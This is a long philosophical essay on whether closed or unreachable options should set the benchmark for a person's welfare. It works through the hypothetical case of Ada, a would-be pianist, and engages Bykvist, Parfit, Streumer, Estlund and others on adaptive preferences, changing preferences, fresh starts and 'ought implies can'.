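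Arneson's theory leads to a similar result. Growing up with few options discredits only the preferences that wouldn't survive ideal deliberation, and at his second stage even some of these may count.

People's powers of reflection may adapt along with their preferences. A woman whose family taught her that study is unfeminine may consider her lack of ambition carefully and approve of it because she believes what they taught her. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* argues that some adaptive preferences are irrational, at least at first sight, because people change the meaning of the reasons behind them. Ada, for example, might have wanted success as a musician and now say that she prefers the office because she is successful there, without noticing that she has changed what she means by "success". This error would be easier to identify than a general lack of autonomy, but it covers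 only some cases, since someone who has simply lost her taste for performing needn't have made it.

Elster's own complaint is mainly about autonomy rather than welfare. He asks whether the Industrial Revolution in Britain was a good thing, assuming it made people's wants grow faster than their means. Suppose people's satisfaction averaged 60 in the old villages, by the standards they had then, and 50 in the factory towns, by the standards they acquired there. Each place was better by its own standards. If we use only rankings, we can't choose between them, but if we add up satisfaction, we have to favour the village. Elster rejects that conclusion because he thinks some gains in autonomy are worth a loss of welfare. He suspects that the villagers were content partly because they had never dared to want more.

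On this argument, resigned people may be well off. If so, it might be correct to give a contented villager the highest welfare rating, and whatever is wrong with his situation would be something other than low welfare. But theorists who idealise preferences don't have to accept that he is well off. They can say that his contentment counts for less if he would have wanted something else had he known more. If he still wouldn't have wanted anything else, it isn't obvious that he is missing out.

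Elster also cites a finding that American soldiers were more frustrated about promotion in the services where promotion was more common. Frequent promotions may have given the soldiers excessive hopes or released them from resignation. Either way, they seem to have measured themselves against what looked possible. A benchmark of open options can likewise rise when more becomes possible. If the college discovers that the colleague lied and reopens its doors to Ada, her shortfall goes back up to 15. This is perverse if the number measures how well off she is, though harmless if it only guides what she could do next.

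### Which missing goods are misfortunes?

If the best life still open to someone is too low a standard for judging whether they are badly off, we need another. In a 1979 article, Richard Kraut contrasts two conceptions of happiness. A person is happy on the first, which is close to Aristotle's, only if they come reasonably near to the best life they are capable of. We judge people by their own standards on the second, which Kraut provisionally defends. Someone who has trained herself to want almost nothing may be happy on the second conception but not on the first.

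Much depends on when the person has to be capable of that life, and with what abilities. McMahan discusses a similar question, using "fortune" to mean how well someone is doing relative to an appropriate standard. A dog may flourish at a low level of welfare that would leave a person very badly off. McMahan thinks we are asking about someone's fortune when we ask whether they are so badly off that justice requires us to compensate them.

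An individual's present capacities can't set the standard for how well off they are. McMahan imagines Bertrand Russell having a stroke that leaves him with the mental life of a contented dog. Russell is doing well relative to the capacities he has left, but he has plainly suffered a catastrophe. The benchmark falls with his mental capacities, just as Ada's falls with her options.

Using the highest capacities someone has ever had gives the right answer about Russell, but not about a baby whose brain damage stops it from developing any further, because the baby never had the capacities that the damage prevents. McMahan therefore also counts the capacities that an individual was born with the potential to develop. On this account, someone is unfortunate if their welfare falls well below what all these capacities would make possible. Healthy babies haven't realised their potential either, but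 McMahan holds that they aren't unfortunate because they haven't yet had the chance to realise it, whereas someone denied an education by others has failed to.

McMahan admits that he cannot answer every objection. Losing a capacity seems worse than losing only the potential for it, so the two need different weights. A baby with brain damage counts as unfortunate while a baby born with the same limitations does not, which may seem arbitrary to someone who sees them in neighbouring cots. It is also hard to separate an individual's own potential from what comes from outside help, since even a healthy child needs care to develop. *Overall Lifelong Fortune* argues that a related account McMahan also defends faces numerous counterexamples and fails for the same basic reason he gives for rejecting a standard based on species.

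Despite these problems, the appeal to potential helps with a case that neither option set handles well, in which the conservatories would never have admitted a talented woman. A concert career was never open to her, so it can't count even as a closed option. But she had the capacities for it from the start, and other people kept her from developing them. By McMahan's standard, that can be a misfortune whether the ban came before her birth or when she was 21.

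But potential alone would count too much, because nearly everyone falls short of the best their capacities allow. Draper points out that, on Feldman's formula, failing to find Aladdin's lamp today has enormous negative value for each of us, since a life with three wishes from a genie would be so much better. Yet it would be absurd to be upset about it. Draper calls such things comparatively bad and distinguishes them from genuine evils, which merit sadness, anger or some other negative feeling.

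In Draper's much smaller example of a real misfortune, unexpected jury duty makes someone miss a long-awaited trip to Barcelona with close friends. The trip was very likely to happen, whereas the lamp doesn't exist. An event can prevent a benefit without being a misfortune. If someone offered a million dollars to the first person to climb Everest barefoot, the cold would prevent everyone from winning, and that would be nobody's misfortune. So Draper proposes that, other things being equal, an event is a misfortune if it prevents someone from receiving a large benefit that they were very likely to receive and were hoping for, and so leaves them with a much worse life.

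Draper means this only as a sufficient condition. A finalist with a one in three chance of winning a million dollars may be badly disappointed to lose, even though winning was never likely. People can also reasonably resent missing out on something they were entitled to, even if they had no prospect of getting it. Draper's example is a woman in a deeply sexist society who inevitably misses the chance to develop her talents. Resentment would be entirely fitting, but disappointment would not, since she had no reason to expect that chance.

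These distinctions separate people whom a single benchmark treats alike. A student who was about to make her debut when a car door crushed her hand has lost something that was nearly hers. The woman whom the conservatories would never have admitted may not have expected a career in music, but she had a claim to be considered. Ada's 2% chance of becoming a composer is more like a lottery ticket, and if she tries and fails, she has little to complain of. Each of these lives might have been worth 100 to the person who missed it, so the size of a shortfall doesn't settle whether it is a misfortune. But Draper's conditions can't replace the shortfall, because they concern which feelings are fitting, not how much better a life would have been.

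### Counting opportunities instead

The colleague's lies still raise a problem even if Ada would never have applied to the college or the music society. Her level and the counterfactual comparison stay the same, but she has fewer choices than before. Some economists would say that this is already a loss. *Preferences versus opportunities* (Fumagalli 2022) examines their proposal that welfare economics should look at people's opportunities rather than at how far their preferences are satisfied.

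The economist Robert Sugden, the main target of Fumagalli's criticism, holds that it is good for people to be free to choose whatever they might come to want. In his view, more opportunity is better for a person whatever her current preferences are, even if they are inconsistent. Adaptive preferences are then not a problem, because the fox loses an opportunity when someone fences off the grapes, even if he no longer wants them. Economists would also no longer need to work out what anyone would want if fully informed, which Sugden thinks they can't do.

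Fumagalli's first difficulty is how to measure opportunity. Sugden compares two sets of options only when one contains everything in the other and something more. The test works for the lies, which leave Ada with two of her four open lives and add nothing. But if the college had turned her away while a garden centre offered her a job, she would have lost one option and gained another, and we couldn't use Sugden's test to judge whether she had more opportunity or less.

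Counting the options doesn't help much, because two jobs in neighbouring offices add less opportunity than an office job and a job at sea. Other economists have tried to measure how varied the options are, but Fumagalli finds that their methods give implausible results and that it is hard to measure variety without asking what people prefer. Sugden suggests that real income can serve as a rough measure of opportunity in competitive markets. Fumagalli replies that markets often aren't competitive. Even if they were, income wouldn't reflect Ada's loss, because the music society never paid its players.

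The second difficulty is that more opportunity may not always be good for a person. Extra options can make decisions harder or feed an addiction, and people often restrict their own choices on purpose. If Ada asks a friend to lock away her television so that she will practise, Sugden's approach gives no value to her ability to restrict her own choices. Sugden thinks such restrictions are sensible only in exceptional cases, but Fumagalli thinks these cases are common. Fumagalli concludes that informed preferences face serious problems, but that opportunities don't provide a better foundation.

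Opportunity sets also shrink in the ordinary course of life. If we compared Ada's opportunities at 20 and at 50 by Sugden's test, she would have lost a great deal however well she had chosen, so a smaller set can't be a sign of harm in itself. Sugden also evaluates policies as possible agreements between people, starting from the options each of them has now, regardless of how they came to have them. The woman whom the government barred from the conservatories thirty years ago would enter the agreement with whatever options she had left, and it wouldn't have to make up for the ones she had lost.

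## Options closed by the person's own past choices

Ada lost the concert career by choosing to give up training. If only open options count, her ideal plan was the pianist's life when she was 20 and is the teacher's life now that she is 50. Under the restrictive answer, then, she has an ideal plan only relative to a time of evaluation.

Raibley asks whether to idealise a person's preferences at 18, 50 or 85, because tastes change with age. But age also determines which lives are still open to a person, and we could choose one age for preferences and another for options. For example, we could consult Ada's tastes at 50 but let her choose among all the lives open to her at 20. It is easier to start by assuming that her idealised preferences never change.

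### Wasted years

We might give Ada one plan for her whole life, drawn up when she starts making serious choices at 20. That plan is the pianist's life, which is worth 100. If she stays in her present job, her life is worth 60 and she ends up 40 points short. If she becomes a teacher at 50, she still ends up 25 points short, however well she teaches, because the comparison includes the years she has already wasted.

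A plan for a whole life has to start at some age, and the choice of age can change the size of a person's shortfall. If Ada could have become a dancer by starting at age 10, and that life would have been worth 110, then starting the plan ten years earlier adds 10 points to her shortfall. The beginning of adulthood seems a sensible starting point because children choose so little for themselves, but it is partly a convention.

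We could instead give Ada a new plan at each age for the time she has left. Suppose she never leaves her current job, the teaching college admits nobody over 55, and by 85 she is too frail to change anything important.

| Ada's age | Best life still open | Shortfall of her actual life |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Concert pianist, 100 | 40 |
| 50 | Piano teacher, 75 | 15 |
| 56 | Amateur player, 70 | 10 |
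| 85 | The life she has led, 60 | 0 |

Her shortfall disappears even though she has only let chances go by. The same happens to everyone, because by death only one life is left in the option set. A man who squandered every opportunity and a woman who used all of hers both die with a shortfall of zero.

We could avoid this by recording each loss when it happens. The best life open to Ada drops by 25 points when the concert career closes, by 5 when she becomes too old for the college, and by 10 when she can no longer take up music again. The losses total 40, which is her shortfall from the plan for her whole life. So anyone who updates the plan but keeps a record of the waste is still using closed options. Unlike the total, the record also shows that most of the loss came in Ada's early twenties. If new options appear, some of the changes are gains, which makes the sum slightly more complicated.

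A third possibility is to judge Ada's life from its end. At 85 she has almost no open options, so a judge who wants to compare her life with alternatives must use closed ones. By then the judge also knows how everything turned out. In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman argues that later events can change what earlier ones contribute to the value of a life. He compares two people who each have ten unhappy years of marriage. One divorces and is happy with someone else, while the other's marriage slowly becomes happy. Even if the two are equally well off every day, Velleman thinks the second life may be better, because the bad years led to the happy ones.

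Ada practised the piano from the age of 8 until she was 20. If she never plays again, those twelve years may look like a waste, but if she becomes a teacher, she will use what she learned. Velleman thinks that later events like this can change how much those years add to her life as a whole, but not how well she was doing at the time. He also observes that almost any childhood could be the start of a good life, but that by middle age there may be only a few good ways to go on.

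Velleman claims only that putting earlier efforts to use is one good thing among others, and it seems reasonable for that to decide between two careers Ada would enjoy equally. If she hated teaching but chose it just so that her practice wasn't wasted, she would be committing the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of carrying on with something only because one has already put effort or money into it.

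Velleman's idea doesn't imply that a bad start is worth having. *All's Well That Ends Well?* tests the related idea that improvement itself makes a life better. In its example, someone has lost all memory of the first half of a successful life, and an investigator telephones with the "good news" that those years were horrible, so the life has improved. Nobody should be pleased to hear this. The paper proposes instead that how well people are doing at the very end of their lives counts for more than how well they are doing at other times. On that view, a good old age could make up for more of Ada's wasted years than an equally good decade in her forties, but she would have no reason to be glad that she wasted them.

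It also matters whether the thirty years after Ada gave up were bad while she was living them. Raibley's *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being* contrasts theories that build the value of a life out of the value of its moments with theories that don't. If the value of a life is the sum of the value of its moments, Ada's years in the office were wasted only to the extent that other years would have contained better moments. A radical alternative is that the value of a life is unrelated to the value of its moments, so a person could do well at every moment and still have a bad life. Most people would want an explanation of what made such a life bad.

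Perhaps Ada should mind the wasted years less, simply because they are over. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagines waking up in hospital, unable to remember whether he had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. He would much rather have had the ten hours, and he thinks most people would agree. But he adds that this attitude doesn't extend to events that give us pride or shame. Ada may reasonably not care how boring the office was when she was 35. But the career she missed would have been an achievement as well as a source of pleasure, so it doesn't obviously matter less now that the time for it has passed.

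### If Ada no longer wants it

Now suppose that at 50 Ada no longer wants to have been a pianist, and that full information would not revive the wish. She has come to care about other things, and isn't merely consoling herself for a career she can no longer have. Her idealised preferences at 20 ranked the concert career first, and at 50 they rank her present life above it.

Parfit asks whether we have any reason to fulfil desires we have lost. Some desires are conditional on our still having them. If I want to swim when the moon rises, I probably want to do so only if I still feel like it then. Parfit imagines a desire without this condition. For fifty years he wants above all that Venice be saved and that he help to save it, so he makes regular payments to a fund. He then finds a new passion and stops caring about Venice. If past desires count as much as present ones, and long-lasting desires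 count for more, the old desires may outweigh everything he will want in the few years he has left, in which case it would be worse for him to stop paying.

Parfit thinks we can usually ignore a desire if we lost it by changing our minds about what is worthwhile, unless we regard the change as a corruption. It is harder to explain why we can ignore desires that simply faded. From age 7 to 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later came to want something else. He lost the desire without coming to think any less of poetry. It is hard to believe that he therefore has a strong reason to write poems now. But if we say he has no such reason because the desire is past, we admit that it matters when someone has a desire. We then need a new explanation of why future desires should count as much as present ones.

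Parfit is asking what a person has reason to do, and Ada can no longer do anything for her old ambition. But how much her lost desires count still affects her benchmark. If they keep their full weight, the concert career may still rank highest because she wanted it so much when she was young. If only her present desires count, it drops below her present life, even though what the career would have been like hasn't changed.

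Velleman suggests that a person's past efforts give a reason to treat some lost desires differently from others. Suppose the person with the unhappy first marriage had always wanted just as strongly to start again with someone new, but had never acted on that wish. Whether the marriage succeeds or the person starts again, one old desire is fulfilled and one is frustrated. Velleman still prefers the ending in which the marriage succeeds, because the person worked for it. If he is right, Ada's ambition to be a pianist may matter more than an equally strong daydream of being an actress, since she practised the piano for twelve years but never auditioned for an acting role.

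In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) considers people whose preferences depend on which life they lead. In one example, a philosopher must choose between teaching in Oxford and becoming a folk fiddler in Sweden, and will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. Ada could be in the same position. The table shows how strongly she would favour each life, where zero means indifference.

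| | Her attitude to the concert life | Her attitude to the office life |
|---|---|---|
| If she leads the concert life | 9 | 2 |
| If she leads the office life | 3 | 6 |

Bykvist objects to letting the Ada who actually exists judge both lives, because that rule is useless to someone making the choice. Ada works in the office, so under this rule the office life is better for her by 6 to 3. If she had become a pianist, the concert life would have been better by 9 to 2. At 20, she would therefore have to know which life she was going to lead before she could work out which was better for her, and by then there would be nothing left to decide.

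Bykvist's solution is to judge each life only by the attitude Ada would have towards it while leading it. We therefore compare the 9 in the table with the 6, and the concert life is better for her. The closed career still ranks first, even though she now disagrees.

The same method can imply that the life she has is better for her. Suppose that as a famous pianist Ada would have had such high standards that she was indifferent to her own career (0) and disliked the thought of the office (−2). As an office worker, she would favour both the concert life (8) and her own (6). She would prefer the concert life whichever life she led, but Bykvist says that the office life is better for her, because she favours it when she has it and would have been indifferent to the concert life if she had led that. Anyone who thinks that a preference which never varies must settle the matter will find this hard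 to accept, but it is a useful warning to people who long for a life they would not have enjoyed.

Full information won't always remove these conflicts. Ada may want to be a pianist only if she would like it, in which case learning that she wouldn't will end the wish. But if she regards music as a calling that matters whether or not she goes on caring about it, the news may not change her mind. Bykvist's method also requires us to compare the strength of attitudes across possible versions of Ada. He suggests measuring how far each version prefers her own life to something she is indifferent to, which is at least no harder than comparing the sizes of other preferences. For simplicity, he also assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout any one life. To apply the method to Ada's actual life, we would first have to combine what she felt about it at different ages.

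Bykvist doesn't think that missing a better life makes the actual one any worse in itself. If Ada regrets missing the concert career, her regret is part of the life she leads, and her attitude to that life as a whole already reflects it. If she has no regrets, Bykvist thinks there is nothing to subtract, since "the absence of a good does not make a bad". His method includes the closed career in the ranking but doesn't lower her level because of it.

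Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, sees a problem with any such method. His example is Paul, a struggling artist who could become a successful banker and would acquire a banker's tastes on the way. With his preferences as an artist, Paul rates his present life 0.8 and the banker's life 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a banker's preferences, he would rate the banker's life 1.

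Suppose we judge each life by the preferences Paul would have in it, which is close to Bykvist's proposal. Paul then gains by becoming a banker, because his score rises from 0.8 to 1. Voorhoeve objects that this ignores how much Paul cares about remaining someone who loves art. On this view, we would have to say that business school is better for him than a studio, even while he dreads becoming someone who would agree.

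If we judge by Paul's present preferences instead, his score falls to 0.3. But if he becomes a banker anyway and is delighted with his life, we would be judging him by values he no longer holds, and we would have to regard an offer to turn him back into a struggling artist as a benefit. Averaging his preferences over time does not solve the problem. If he has held an artist's values for thirty years and a banker's for ten, the average may imply that he should take evening classes in art appreciation, although he now sees no point in them. Voorhoeve concludes that we should seek a measure based on things that people with different values can all recognise as good, such as health, friendship and the chance to develop one's own tastes.

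The objection to judging by later preferences seems strongest when someone is still choosing. At 20, Ada could reasonably say that she didn't want to become a woman who was happy without music, and a theory that treated this as mere prejudice would miss something important to her. The objection has less force when we compare two whole lives afterwards, because neither version of Ada need fear becoming the other. For that comparison, Bykvist's method seems better than letting the 20-year-old or the 50-year-old judge everything. One disadvantage is that a life can come to rank above a better one just because the person comes to adore it. If Ada's attitude to the office life rose from 6 to 10, the method would rank it as her best life, but we might want to know why her attitude had changed before agreeing.

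### Self-reproach and fresh starts

People may feel that Ada has less cause for complaint because the decision was hers. Rawls holds that a rational person always acts so that he need never blame himself, however his plans turn out. This doesn't require him to be right. Suppose Ada thought carefully at 20, consulted her teachers, and gave up because they wrongly told her that she had no future in music. She may regret the result, but she has no reason to blame herself, as she would if she had given up in a temper after one bad lesson. Whether she should blame herself depends on how she made the decision, but the shortfall doesn't, because the concert career would have been worth 100 either way.

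Rawls compares a person at different ages to different people who have claims on each other. She should not be able to complain at one time about what she did at another, so a good plan is one she could affirm at every stage. This may be impossible if her values are going to change a great deal. Rawls's advice to postpone decisions is more practical. Other things being equal, a rational plan leaves our options open until we have a clear view of the facts, so Ada might have taken a year off before giving up her place. But Rawls also says it is reasonable to stop deliberating once further thought is not worth the effort, so someone who follows all his advice can still close off the best life she could have had.

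In *Freedom with forgiveness*, the economist Marc Fleurbaey (2005) defends giving a fresh start to people who come to think that they mismanaged their resources earlier in life. He argues that being able to change one's mind is an important freedom, and he challenges the intuition that it is unfair to tax someone who has always been frugal to help a spendthrift who is now sorry.

Albertsen's *Fresh Starts for Poor Health Choices* (2015) examines Vansteenkiste, Devooght and Schokkaert's version of the idea for health. Everyone has 300 units to spend, 150 in each half of life. Half the population live healthily throughout, a quarter live unhealthily throughout, and a quarter live unhealthily at first and then regret it. Since the regretful now see no value in how they spent their first 150 units, the proposal counts them as having had only 150, while everyone else has had 300. To equalise the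 totals, the state taxes everybody 30 units in the first half and gives each of the regretful 120 units for healthy activities in the second. Everyone then has 270 by their own present standards.

Albertsen points out that the more people spend on what they later regret, the more they can claim. Someone who spent 200 units on unhealthy living in the first half would have only 100 units that counted, so the others would have to pay more to help. People can also regret twice. With three periods of 100 units each, a person could live unhealthily, reform with the help of a grant, and then regret having reformed. By Albertsen's figures, a second grant would bring the total such people could spend on living to 420 units, compared with 260 for everyone else.

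The proposal also seems to exaggerate how badly off people with regrets are. They presumably enjoyed their unhealthy evenings. On the values-based theory Raibley sets out, an activity benefits people in proportion to how much they care about it at the time, so later regret can't make the benefit zero. But Fleurbaey's appeal to freedom concerns what people can do next, so it doesn't depend on the benefit being zero. A person who has spent everything can do very little, whether or not the spending was worthwhile.

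Another objection is that people might pretend to regret their choices to get the money. This is a smaller problem if the help is useful only to those who have really changed. For instance, a voucher for the teaching course would be worth nothing to someone who did not want to teach. People might still be more careless when young if they knew help was coming. Fleurbaey finds that forgiving policies remain significantly different from unforgiving ones even when people can misrepresent their preferences, but that the best policy also limits what people can do early on, for example by making them save. A conservatory could similarly keep a student's place open for a year after she resigned.

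*Fresh starts*, a chapter by Fleurbaey, distinguishes regret that comes from learning something from regret that comes from a change in preferences. The distinction matters for idealised preferences. If Ada gave up because she underestimated her talent, she would have chosen differently at 20 with full information, and her decision was a mistake by her own standards at the time. If she gave up because she cared more about other things, and fell in love with music only at 40, full information at 20 would not have changed her mind. The life she chose was perhaps the best one for her at 20, and it looks like a mistake only by the tastes she has now.

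A fresh start can't give Ada the concert career. At most it can pay for the course, or for a year off work to practise. Whether other people should pay for that may well depend on how she came to need it, as Arneson's discussion of careless choices suggests. But it would be strange if her responsibility for giving up the piano made the life she missed any less good.

### Branches already passed

Theorists of rational choice, who represent a series of decisions as a tree, similarly disagree about whether the branches a person has passed should affect what she does next. The economist Peter Hammond holds that a rational person considers only the remaining branches and their consequences at each point in the tree. He uses this rule to argue that a rational person's ranking of two outcomes can't depend on what might have happened instead.

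Mark Machina, also an economist, replied in 1989 with the example of a mother who has two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and one treat that can't be split. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply hand it to either. Suppose giving one of them the treat is worth 10 to her, plus another 2 if both had an equal chance. Tossing the coin is worth 12 and handing over the treat without a toss is worth 10, so she tosses the coin. Abigail wins. Benjamin now points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss it again.

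If she ignores the part of the decision tree already behind her and applies her original preferences to the rest, Benjamin is right to want another toss, because it is worth 12 and giving Abigail the treat is worth 10. But the same reasoning applies after every toss, so nobody ever gets the treat, an outcome worth 0. If she foresees this, the best she can do is hand over the treat at the start without tossing, which is worth 10.

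Machina thinks the mother should tell Benjamin that he has had his chance. The first toss is over, but it was fair because Benjamin ran the risk of losing. The whole tree shows why she shouldn't toss again. If she does so whenever Abigail wins the first time, Abigail has one chance in four of getting the treat and Benjamin has three in four. Because the chances are no longer equal, that plan is worth only 10. Accepting the first result is worth 12, so she should accept it.

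Defenders of Hammond's rule can reach the same verdict by describing the outcomes more fully. If "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat", then the fairness of the toss is part of the remaining branch, and the mother can ignore everything outside that branch. This is like counting teaching before and after the concert career closes as two different lives, and it needs the same limits.

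The philosopher Edward McClennen gives the mother another way to keep to the result. A resolute chooser settles on a plan and carries it out because she settled on it, even if she would have chosen differently later without the plan. The mother resolves beforehand to toss once and accept the result, so she ends up with 12. On Machina's account, she does not want to toss again, because her preferences already reflect the first toss. A resolute chooser, by contrast, may be tempted to toss again and still keep to her plan. Critics doubt that this is rational. They ask why an earlier decision should stop her if her present preferences favour another toss.

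Like the restrictive answer about welfare, Hammond's rule ignores every branch already passed, but it is a rule about what to choose, and nobody suggests that Ada should choose a life she can't have. The mother has a reason to ignore past branches because she still has to decide what to do with the treat. Someone who asks how far Ada's life has fallen below the best she could have led has no such decision to make, and so has no similar reason to ignore the options Ada had lost by 50.

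Machina's point applies better here, because the past can change how good the remaining lives are. Suppose 5 of the 75 points for teaching come from using Ada's twelve years of practice, and running a garden centre would be worth 72. She should teach if we count her whole life, but if we ignore her past and everything that depends on it, teaching drops to 70 and the garden centre comes first. An option she didn't take can also matter, much as Benjamin's lost chance does, if losing the chance to perform makes teaching painful. None of this settles whether the pianist's life should be the benchmark.

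McClennen's idea of the resolute chooser bears mainly on which options are open to Ada. If she knows she would drop out of the teaching course in the first winter, it is sensible for her to stay in her present job, which is worth 60. If she can resolve in September to stay on the course until the summer, and then do so because she resolved to, she can have the teaching life, which is worth 75. A resolution can help her reach a better life, but having kept one doesn't show that the life was better. If Ada had vowed at 20 never to touch a piano again and had kept her word for thirty years, we might admire her constancy and still think she would have been better off breaking the vow at 21.

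## How much an unreachable ideal can still claim

At 50, Ada can do nothing to make it the case that she became a concert pianist. A supporter of the restrictive answer can turn this into an argument that the concert career is no longer part of her good:

- If a life is part of what is good for Ada, she has a reason to lead it.
- Nobody has a reason to do what they can't do.
- So a life that Ada can't lead is no part of what is good for her.

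The conclusion follows from the premises, and both premises sound reasonable. People mostly ask what is good for them in order to decide what to do, so it would be odd if the answer gave them no reason to do anything. The claim about impossible actions is related to the principle that a person ought to do something only if they can do it ("ought" implies "can").

### Reasons to do the impossible

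*I Ought to Reply, So I Can* (Streumer, 2018) argues that there can be a reason for a person to do something only if they can do it. Streumer uses "reason" to mean a consideration that counts in favour of an action and that the person should take into account when deliberating.

Jane, an ordinary human being, plainly seems to have no reason to travel back in time and prevent slavery and the two world wars. She also has no reason to cross the world in thirty seconds and stop a plane crash, or to develop medicines against every known disease by the end of the week. We could explain the first case by saying that nobody has a reason to travel in time, but we would then need a separate rule for each of the others. Streumer thinks the simplest explanation is that Jane can't do any of these things.

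Streumer also compares people with tables and chairs, which have no reasons to do anything because they can't act. Someone who can't perform a particular action is in the same position with regard to it. Critics reply that furniture has no reasons because it isn't rational and has no intentions. Streumer responds with the example of Kate, who is irreversibly paralysed but still rational. If rationality and intentions were enough, she would have reasons to perform a great many actions that she can't perform. This example seems less decisive than the one about Jane, because if Kate's child fell over in front of her, many people would say that she had every reason to pick him up but couldn't.

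A further argument is that if people had reasons to do the impossible, their reasons to prevent past wars would outweigh almost all their other reasons, because the past contains so much suffering. Careful deliberation would then nearly always end in an attempt to change the past. On a smaller scale, whenever Ada wondered what to do with the rest of her life, she would have to conclude that she had most reason to go back and finish her training.

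One could say instead that people have such reasons but should try to do only what they can. Streumer answers that the reasons would then make no difference to what anyone decided, and that anything that can't affect deliberation isn't a reason. This argument is convincing about reasons in Streumer's sense, but it leaves open whether a life Ada can't lead might matter to her in some other way.

Preference theorists can't take the premise for granted, though. Some philosophers hold that a desire gives a person a reason to act insofar as the action would help bring about what they want. Sinclair examines this view in *Promotionalism, Motivationalism and Reasons to Perform Physically Impossible Actions*. One difficulty for it is that physically impossible actions would often help a great deal. If Ada wishes she had been a pianist, travelling back to her twenties would greatly help her get what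 she wants. A theorist who derives reasons from desires therefore has to add a requirement of ability or explain the connection differently.

The premise would also exclude less if the philosopher Jack Spencer is right that people can have the ability to do impossible things. Hausmann (2026) replies in *It Is Impossible to Be Able to Do the Impossible* that anyone with such an ability would have inconsistent obligations. Ada's case doesn't depend on this dispute, because nobody would say that at 50 she is able to have had a different youth.

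### Too late for lunch

Surveys seem to show that many people reject "ought" implies "can". In one story, which Streumer discusses, Adams has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. He decides he doesn't want to go and stays at home until 11.45. About 60% of participants judged that Adams ought to keep his promise, even though they knew he couldn't. In another team's version, a car accident makes it physically impossible for him to get there, and 80% said he ought to keep it. But when the first team tried a similar version, 68% denied that he ought to.

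Streumer thinks we have to say when it is true that a person ought to do something, as well as what they ought to do. On this view, it is true at a given time that Adams ought to meet Brown at noon only if Adams can still do so at that time. It therefore stops being true at 11.30, after which Adams can no longer get there by noon. Anyone who rejects this must still say that it stops being true at some point, presumably noon, because after noon Adams could keep the appointment only by changing the past. But Adams would already have to change the past to keep it at 11.31. When other researchers offered participants answers that mentioned times, the responses fitted Streumer's version of the principle that "ought" implies "can".

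On this version, it is still true after 11.30 that Adams ought to have met Brown, that he ought not to have made himself unable to, and that he is to blame for not turning up. These judgements all compare what he did with something he can no longer do. Similarly, Ada has had no reason to pursue the concert career since it closed, but if giving up at 20 was a mistake by her own standards, it is still true that she ought to have stayed. Streumer's defence of the premise therefore gives no reason to stop making comparisons with closed options.

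### Regret, apology and a letter to the college

The other premise was that a life can be part of Ada's good only if she has a reason to lead it. But a life can also give her reasons to feel or do other things, and the premise leaves these out.

Most clearly, an unreachable ideal can still give someone reason for regret. *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment*, a review of a book by the philosopher Valerie Tiberius, observes that if someone judges a thing valuable but would hardly regret its not happening, we may wonder whether they really value it. So it would be strange to tell Ada that she may keep valuing a performer's life but has no reason to regret missing it.

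Adams can't meet Brown at noon, but he can ring to apologise, and his reason is that he should have been there. Similarly, the government that barred women from the conservatories can't give a woman of 50 the career she missed. It can apologise to her, but it has to mention that career to explain what it is apologising for.

Hope is more closely tied to the options still open. Ada can hope that her music will be among the 2% that succeeds, but she can't sensibly hope to have made her debut at 26.

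A closed option can give someone a reason to try to reopen it. Suppose Ada is 56 and the teaching college admits nobody over 55. She can't enrol, but she can ask the governors to drop the age limit. Ulrike Heuer holds that a person can have a reason to do something she can't do, provided she can take efficient steps towards doing it. On that view, Ada may have a reason to enrol even before the governors reply. Streumer (2010) rejects Heuer's examples in *Reasons, impossibility and efficient steps*, and would presumably say that Ada has a reason to ask the governors but no reason yet to enrol.

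Either way, her reason comes from the value of a life that is closed to her when she writes to the governors. If teaching would be worth 75 to her and amateur playing 70, and there is a 20% chance that the governors will agree, the letter is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1 point, less the trouble of writing it. If we ignored the teaching life because she can't enrol, the letter would look pointless. A life with a 20% chance of reopening was arguably never quite closed, but then we can't list Ada's open options without considering what she might persuade other people to do.

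All of these are reasons for things Ada or others can do or feel, so they can exist even if no one has a reason to do the impossible. But they undermine the claim that a good life must give her a reason to lead it. A more modest claim is that Ada would have a reason to lead a life that is good for her if she could. This is close to Sidgwick's simpler definition, on which a thing is good to the degree that we would want it if we thought we could get it. But the modest claim doesn't support the conclusion, because Ada would also have a reason to pursue the concert career if she could.

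The original argument also proves too much, because it implies that health is no part of the good of a man with an incurable illness. That would make it hard to explain why his illness is bad for him.

Some philosophers loosen the link with action further. *An Analysis of Prudential Value* proposes that something is good for you if it contributes to the desirability of being in your position, and connects this with concern, love, pity and envy. We can pity a dying man even when nobody can do anything about his condition. *Normativity, prudence and welfare* separates claims about what it is prudent to do from claims about welfare, and raises objections to the idea that claims about welfare are normative at all. It also acknowledges a difficulty for that position, since people who disagree about what welfare is seem to disagree about more than a description. We probably don't need to go so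 far, because it is hard to see why we should care about a person's good if it never gave anyone a reason for anything.

### Standards nobody will meet

Political philosophers have a similar dispute about what people *won't* do. Critics often dismiss a theory of justice as utopian because no society is ever likely to live up to it. Estlund (2014), in *Utopophobia*, argues that this is no defect in the theory, because the theorist never claimed that people would behave that well.

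Estlund thinks critics tend to confuse an improbable action with one that is beyond a person's abilities. Estlund will almost certainly never dance like a chicken while giving a lecture, but could easily do it, and the dance doesn't get harder as it gets less likely.

Estlund (2020), in *Precis of Utopophobia*, extends the point to people who can't bring themselves to do what they should. In one example, Bill dumps his rubbish because he is too selfish to take it to the kerb. He has no phobia or compulsion, and nobody would accept his selfishness as an excuse. Nina and Kim offer the same excuse, but it would be no better if the whole human race offered it. So even if selfishness is part of human nature, a theory that requires people to be less selfish may still be correct.

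Ada could lead the teaching life but wouldn't, because she would get bored and drop out. Estlund's reasoning supports keeping that life in the standard, but this support doesn't extend to the concert career. Estlund grants, for the sake of argument, that people aren't required to do what they are unable to do, so the main argument doesn't apply to standards that nobody can meet.

Estlund doubts that justice has this limit. People probably can't make everyone's fortunes exactly equal, or exactly proportionate to their goodness, yet justice might consist in one of these. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that if justice means each person getting her due, what is due to her doesn't depend on whether anyone can provide it. Cohen's principles would state what we ought to do if we can. Estlund finds this plausible but leaves the question open. If Cohen is right about justice, it is easier to believe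 that a life Ada can't lead can still set the standard for her welfare.

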